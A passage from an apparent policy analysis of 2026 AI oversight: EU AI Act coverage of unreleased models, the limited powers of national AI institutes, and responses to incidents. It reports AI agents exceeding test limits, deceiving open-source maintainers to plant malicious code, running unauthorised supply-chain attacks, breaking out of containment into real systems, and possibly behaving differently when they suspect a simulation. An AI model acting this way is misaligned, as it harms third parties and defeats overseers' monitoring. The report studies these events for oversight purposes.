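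On the narrow reading, the Act doesn't cover a model before it is placed on the EU market. The Act applies to developers who place general-purpose models on the market, which, under the definitions reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, means first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. It also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion, quoted in full in Khutsishvili's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

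The wording of Article 2 strengthens this reading. The Act covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, when a company places them on the market or puts them into service, including for its own use. For models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that someone could use this difference to argue that the Act doesn't cover the internal use of a model.

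Supporters of the wide reading cite Recital 97 in the Act's preamble. Under the recital, if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The obligations should not apply if the model is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they keep it in-house.

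Two further points support the wide reading. Developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will meet the condition for high-impact capabilities. They can know this long before release, so at least one duty seems to apply during development. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count some internal uses as placing a model on the market, and treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. If OpenAI had made an internal model from the same training run as one already on sale, the Commission could argue that the two were legally one model.

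The wide reading also has weaknesses. A recital can help a court interpret an ambiguous article but can't create a duty that the articles exclude, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. A system also counts as put into service only if its use is in the EU, so the wide reading is hard to apply to a model that a company in California uses only in its own offices.

Apollo Research takes a position between the two, interpreting the exclusion for research and testing as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external. Under this interpretation, the exclusion would no longer apply to a model that a company's engineers used every day to write code. It would still apply to a model undergoing a security test, which is the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of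 an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside a closed environment.

The narrow reading therefore seems stronger for a model that exists only in a laboratory's tests, and the wide reading for a model in regular internal use or closely related to a product on sale. No court has ruled on the question. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, complained that the rules do not apply to the testing phase and leave Europeans "unprotected", The New Indian Express reported. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards against any developer whose loss of control affects the EU's internal market. He did not cite an article, and the Act does not state that condition in those words.

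The scientific panel can send alerts only about general-purpose models, so on the narrow reading it could not send one about an unreleased research model, even if that model had already attacked a company in Europe. The Commission can partly avoid this problem by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their experiments, since both sell models in the EU and their containment practices are evidence of how carefully they manage risks in general.

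### What the Commission did from August to November 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the enforcement powers began, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about recent hacking incidents before making them public. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express.

The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that officials had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in November, according to the Portuguese news site ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). By early October the Commission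 had sent more than 30 requests, on subjects ranging from copyright to cybersecurity, The New Indian Express reported.

The panel became involved on 9 October, at its special meeting with Virkkunen. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, some of them from the panel. The Commission says it asked about every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. Uuk noted in his newsletter that it also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

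Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists in Lisbon that the earlier answers had not been enough. She said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. If so, even the threat of a fine cannot make a request for information reveal every incident, because a developer can only hand over what it has noticed.

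The panel met in person for the first time at its regular meeting on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work. Nearly six months after their appointment, the members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

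As of 25 November 2026, there was no public record of a qualified alert, an evaluation under Article 92, formal proceedings or a fine against a model developer under the Act. It is fairly certain that no fine had been issued, but an alert could have remained confidential. EU officials tested Anthropic's Mythos after a long delay, but the Commission has announced no decision demanding access, so Anthropic may have granted it voluntarily. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, but Virkkunen said in November that investigations could follow. The Commission has opened a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)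 reported.

### Complaints about pace and resources

Fourteen weeks passed between the officials' remarks in July and the specific questions of 6 November. If the panel had sent a complete alert on the day of its special meeting, the AI Office would have had to decide by 23 October whether to act. It might still have chosen to ask questions, so the alert would have saved at most two weeks, less than the delay before the panel met.

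Critics want the Commission to do more than ask. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Virkkunen's remark about the press supports their point.

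In July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP in October that the office needed "far more people and technical expertise", in a report carried by The New Indian Express. Enforcement may also depend on politics. An EU official who spoke anonymously admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

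Regnier insists that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and are working because they have already made companies give information to regulators. He declined to say what the companies had disclosed, so outsiders can't judge how much the requests achieved. In the Commission's defence, its powers were less than four months old in late November, and if it rushed an order that a court then annulled, the next one could be harder to impose.

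The Commission is also still working out its methods. On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The 2026 regulation already allows the Commission to demand that level of access. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should qualify as an embedded evaluator, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their findings.

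## Can national AI safety and security institutes compel anyone?

As of December 2026, the British and American institutes cannot make a developer hand over a model, hold back a release or fix a fault, and no law requires the ministers and officials who read their findings to act on them. The institutes have to ask developers for access, whereas the European Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own staff have.

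### The UK AI Security Institute

Ministers set up the UK's AI Security Institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without an Act of Parliament, and they could close it without one. It now sits in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Its staff are civil servants who answer to ministers.

The institute gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. A memorandum records intentions and is normally not a contract, so a company that stopped cooperating would break no law. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Microsoft signed agreements on pre-release review with the British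 and American institutes on the same day in 2026, and the British agreement was deliberately broader.

If the institute's testers find a serious flaw before a launch, the company still decides whether to release the model. After the launch, the testers can use the model as any customer can, so the agreements matter most for access that customers never get, such as to early versions or a model with its safety filters switched off.

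Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. They said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the subjects the institute might warn about. The institute had no legal powers before the change and gained none from it.

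Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. An institute that can pay for more staff and better tests has something useful to offer developers in return for access, which is probably its closest thing to leverage.

### The missing British bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. On 7 September 2026, the government published an update on its AI work that listed no frontier AI bill.

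A week after that, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. By convention, ministers reply to a committee's report within about two months. Parliament cannot enforce this convention in court, and ministers can satisfy it by replying that they reject the recommendations.

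Even if ministers accepted the committee's recommendation for a single AI regulator, the institute might not gain any powers. The regulator would have to deal with matters far from the institute's work, such as automated decisions about benefits or policing, and the government could set it up as a separate body. The institute's warnings would then still have no legal force unless the law required the regulator to act on its findings.

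### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mehta describes the change as a move towards standards and innovation, and expects that any future duty to report safety problems would have to contend with that focus.

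On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its parent agency, NIST, also renamed its AI page. *Super intelligence* (2017), as revised the day after the order, lists research, testing, guidelines, standards and help with good practice, but not enforcement.

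For a time the United States had a compulsory rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a law on industrial production in emergencies to direct the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The department proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024 but never finalised them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. Congress had no part in issuing or revoking the order.

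### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

The centre's access also depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave these arrangements a common framework. Under the order, agencies must design a scheme in which developers can let officials examine "covered frontier models" first, for at most 30 days, before any other trusted partner receives them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order specifies that this does not authorise compulsory licensing, clearance or permits for new models. Since 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered three days of access, or none, would presumably comply.

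An earlier draft of the order proposed a 90-day period. Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry, including from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the signed version cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

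The administration has kept its detailed rules private, and smaller developers were unhappy about it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. Because the rules are private, outsiders cannot check which models count as covered, what a developer hands over, or what the government does with a bad result.

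The federal government can restrict a model by other means, as it did with its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, but that power belongs to a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security. If the centre's testers found something alarming, they could report it to the bureau, which would have no legal duty to act on it.

### Who the American centre reports to

The centre formally answers to NIST and through it to the Commerce Secretary, but in practice it has answered to several officials in 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report of 12 October based on the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for the move. The three would report to Michael Kratsios,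 who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier.

By 8 November, two former officials had told Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

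Some of the critics quoted in the same report fear that officials close to the president could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness could bring the centre attention and money. Both may be right. Unlike most warnings, one that goes straight to the White House reaches people with the authority to act. But an informal arrangement leaves no record of what they received, and nobody outside would know if they ignored a finding, particularly while the centre publishes nothing.

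### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report in a conservative outlet, quotes the terms. Each company will:

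- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes any problems.

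The companies will also meet to agree on standards. They concede that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The "super intelligence" safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord does not appoint a common government auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

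As a warning channel, the accord has a gap because none of its four layers provides for sending an auditor's report to the government or gives CAISSI a role. An auditor who discovers that a model has been breaking into other companies' servers, for example, reports to a committee of the developer's board. The committee must ensure that the company remedies the problem, but the company made that commitment only to itself. As of 8 November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies were keeping their commitments.

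The accord may still have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can take action against companies that deceive their customers. If a signatory advertised independent audits but had never commissioned one, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive, whatever the accord's legal status. Because the FTC would be punishing a false statement, this would not help if an audit took place and found a serious danger.

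### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

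The Super Intelligence Force's main task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its leaders are also to deal with consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It has 120 days to report on risks and on the proper role of the federal government. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the Force will also look at how companies report AI breaches and hacks, and at how the government could respond better under its existing powers. A response limited to those powers cannot give CAISSI new ones.

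The United States now has a senior official who could be called responsible for AI, which Britain arguably lacks. But the centre's testers could take an urgent finding to the acting director, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross, or Clayton, and no public rule determines who must respond. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael presents model safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret at the executive's discretion.

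### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, before the elections, the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). This would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but a permanent centre could still depend on developers' goodwill. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

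On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would go much further. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, developers of covered models would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine each model before its first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

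That would be a duty to act, and it would fall on the developer. The bill also puts pressure on the government, because a developer may go ahead if the review is not finished in time, whereas in the EU a qualified alert that the AI Office neglects stays open. The bill's deadline protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means that an overworked agency would approve models by default. If the NSA received three complicated models in the same month, the one that looked least urgent might reach the public before anyone had finished examining it.

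The bill gives this power to the NSA, not to CAISSI. The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, would write the rules, and the NSA would do the testing. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has plenty of both, but it also looks for software flaws to exploit, so developers may hesitate to give it their best hacking model.

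Two other House bills would give powers to other bodies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Department first, so CAISSI's testers might have input through their parent department. The bill does not cover incidents during structured testing or systems that a company does not offer to others, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill. The FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, concerns transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan is rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte.

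None of these is likely to become law soon. Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models but calls the timing uncertain under a divided government.

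### South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korea comes closest to making its institute part of a system with legal force. Its AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, lets the science minister run an AI safety institute. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, must assess and reduce risks and monitor for safety incidents. The minister can demand documents, send investigators, and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

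The Korean institute's warnings go to a minister who can issue an order in response but does not have to. The maximum fine for defying an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which might be less than a large American developer would spend on legal review of the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but it sets no penalties for ignoring that guidance. Japan's institute predates the law and gets no powers from it. Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, has none either. A Canadian bill would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact AI system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, but it died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

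| Institute | Legal footing | How it sees unreleased models | Who could order a fix | What its warning requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute | Agreements with developers | Nobody, under AI law | Nothing |
| CAISSI, United States | No statute; a bill is pending | Agreements, with up to 30 days' access under the June order | Nobody, under AI law | Nothing |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Cooperation, backed by the minister's power to investigate | The science minister, for breaches of the Act | Nothing, but the minister may act |
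| Japan | No statute of its own | Cooperation | Nobody; the government may advise | Nothing |
| Canada | No statute | Cooperation | Nobody, under AI law | Nothing |

None of the five institutes can impose as strong a duty to respond as the EU's scientific panel, whose alerts at least oblige the AI Office to reach a decision. Only the Korean institute sends its warnings to a recipient with powers created for the purpose.

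### The international network

Ten members launched the institutes' network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to cooperate on research, testing and common guidance, but their founding statement is not a treaty, sets no deadlines and creates no duty to pass on a warning. At the end of 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as London and Washington had done with their own institutes, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

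Most of the institutes' joint work is running the same tests in several countries and comparing the results. This helps warnings indirectly, because a minister in Tokyo will take a British result more seriously if Japanese testers know how the British got it. The first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, so the testers needed no company's permission. But the models that governments worry about most usually stay on their developers' servers.

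Confidentiality agreements also limit the network. If the British institute found a dangerous ability in a model it had seen under such an agreement, it might need the developer's consent before telling Canada. The British government has said it shares findings with counterparts abroad, but it chooses which ones and when.

### The case for voluntary access, and the case against

Supporters of the present arrangement argue that companies are more open with people who can't punish them. A developer may show an institute a half-finished model, and admit to problems with it, because the testers will not open a case against it. The institute then learns of a danger while the developer can still fix it easily. A regulator who makes a formal demand may get only what the demand specifies.

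Governments can sign a voluntary agreement in weeks, whereas the EU could not enforce the AI Act's rules on models until two years after the Act entered into force. Voluntary agreements also avoid the argument over whether the EU's rules cover a model before it goes on sale, since a company can consent to a test at any stage. And legal power does not guarantee access, as the EU's long wait for Mythos showed.

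Opponents reply that the developer controls the test, since it picks the version, the dates and the depth of access, and can end the arrangement. The Associated Press makes this point about the private evaluation firms that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted, whose access the companies can limit and whose services they can drop. The same is true of a government institute without legal powers. The clearest evidence is the June order, which cut the examination from 90 days to 30 after the industry objected to its length.

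Test results depend on the tester's depth of access. Mehta notes that national institutes often get narrower access than a company's own testers, and proposes to discount their hours accordingly. In his provisional scheme, an hour with a model's full internals counts as one and an hour through the ordinary public interface counts as 0.2, so a hundred hours of testing through that interface would count as twenty. The weights are illustrative and he has not calibrated them, but they address a real problem, since a short report of "no dangerous behaviour found" reads the same after either kind of test.

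Relying on voluntary access is a bigger problem when institutes test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate them, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and testers can see that mistake only by following every step. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether testers can see every step.

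The disagreement is largely about what companies would do if testers had powers to compel them, and there is little evidence about this. The claim that compulsion would destroy trust depends on the assumption that a regulator must always use force, but the European Commission tries informal dialogue first. Its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic do not clearly support either side. The companies volunteered some incidents just before the Commission's powers began, but the Commission learned of others from the press.

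A law could keep the informal testing and add a power to demand access when a developer refuses. Testers would still cooperate with companies most of the time. It is harder to decide whether testers should also be able to delay a release, because a company that expects a bad result to cost it a month of sales has a reason to show them as little as it can.

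## What happened after the AI warnings and incidents of 2026?

The national institutes cannot compel anyone to act, so we can judge the force of their warnings only by what people did after receiving them. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published several alarming findings, AI agents entered computer systems without permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back or suspended a model.

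A warning plausibly caused a response if the recipient had it before responding, gave it as a reason, and had no other strong reason to do the same thing. There are few cases to check, and they are not a fair sample. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards of its model Fable 5 with the US government, the British institute and others before release. If the testers found a fault and Anthropic quietly repaired it, a private warning worked and nobody outside would know. The public cases therefore probably lean towards warnings that came late or were ignored.

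### The April evaluation of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it off general sale because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. It also started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The British institute, AISI, published its own test results later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the network had no active defenders, and the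 model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them.

The institute addressed this warning to organisations in general. It advised them to install security updates, control access and keep logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. It did not ask any particular minister, regulator or company to act.

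Anthropic kept the model restricted, but it had decided to do so before the institute published anything. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the expert challenges of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI still released it widely, and sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that no cyber catastrophe followed. The two developers made opposite decisions after similar findings, so their own judgement evidently counted for more than the institute's results.

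Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same network in six of ten attempts, and a second network that no model had finished before in three of ten. In June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, on general sale. The April finding most clearly affected the institute, which then built harder tests with the NCSC's advice.

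### The August report on the institute's own tests

The next warning, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), covers 122 of the institute's own test runs in late July, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people to win approval, but one of the project's maintainers refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

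A single agent carried out most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so the behaviour was less widespread than it might seem from the total. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in its instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

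The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and the tests were stopped within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), which published its own account the next day. Before going public, the institute also informed GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted.

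AISI then began requiring its staff to justify giving agents internet access. It also started building monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the incident. It says it published an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. The warning clearly caused these changes, but AISI ran the tests and could correct them without anyone's permission, so its quick response is poor evidence of its influence over others.

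OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including when testers may enable internet access and how they report incidents. It cited the institute's notice, so the notice is a plausible cause. But Irregular, a private testing firm, had reported a similar problem to OpenAI on 29 July, after a faulty set-up let a model break into a real website that had the same name as an invented target. OpenAI was also still dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face. Any one of these might have prompted the review.

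### The September findings on GPT-6 Astra

After the July incident, AISI studied whether newer models would behave similarly in a simulation that touched no live systems. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the model's safety filters switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) without authorisation in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

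Clear instructions made a large difference. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software-security company Socket, gives counts of 60 in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed, and 2 in 500 when they prohibited it. The 12% rate is well below the headline figure, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up. The institute also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

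OpenAI had given customers a more reassuring picture in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, where it described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket reports that in a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. The results are compatible, because OpenAI tested everyday programming and the institute ran a hacking exercise with the filters off. But someone who had read only the system card would have expected the institute to find an improvement.

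OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI published its findings 25 days later, on 28 September. If OpenAI had received the findings before the launch, it went ahead anyway and relied on its filters to block such attacks.

The precautions that OpenAI took before the launch followed its own tests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was "critical", the top level in its internal safety rules. It later concluded that the model met that threshold, and that safeguards had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users. The August warning came more than seven weeks before the institute published its findings, so those findings could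 not have influenced it, though the institute may have done so in private.

In Britain, attention turned to whether AISI would keep its access to new models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI confirmed that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had secured access to the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. There is no evidence that AISI's findings prompted the American request, but such a request could prevent a warning because AISI can't report on a model it hasn't seen.

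### The Prime Minister's response to the December findings

The most senior response to a warning came at the end of November, after AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike the April network, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. Both models took control of it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

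The institute again listed caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. Even so, the result surprised the institute, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the tests to remain difficult for much longer, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

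AISI gave the findings to Prime Minister Andy Burnham before publishing them on 1 December. On 30 November he told Parliament's Liaison Committee that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He had already questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks, as reported in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. At his request, the institute published its briefing letter to him.

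The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks, fix flaws within hours and disconnect old systems they could not protect. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

Burnham's statement is the best evidence from 2026 that a warning by the institute moved a government, since he had the findings beforehand and cited the institute's view. But he had another strong reason to speak. The previous week, a cyberattack that he described as "enabled using AI tools" had taken down services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people.

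None of his measures applied to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when the institute published its results. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the one on sale had stricter safeguards.

### How long two victims waited

The incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia show how soon the people affected learn that an AI agent has been inside their systems, which is a simpler matter than influence. The table compares them with AISI's July incident. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of the attack.

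| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | The Australian government, from OpenAI, on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The public, from Hugging Face, on 16 July; OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July |
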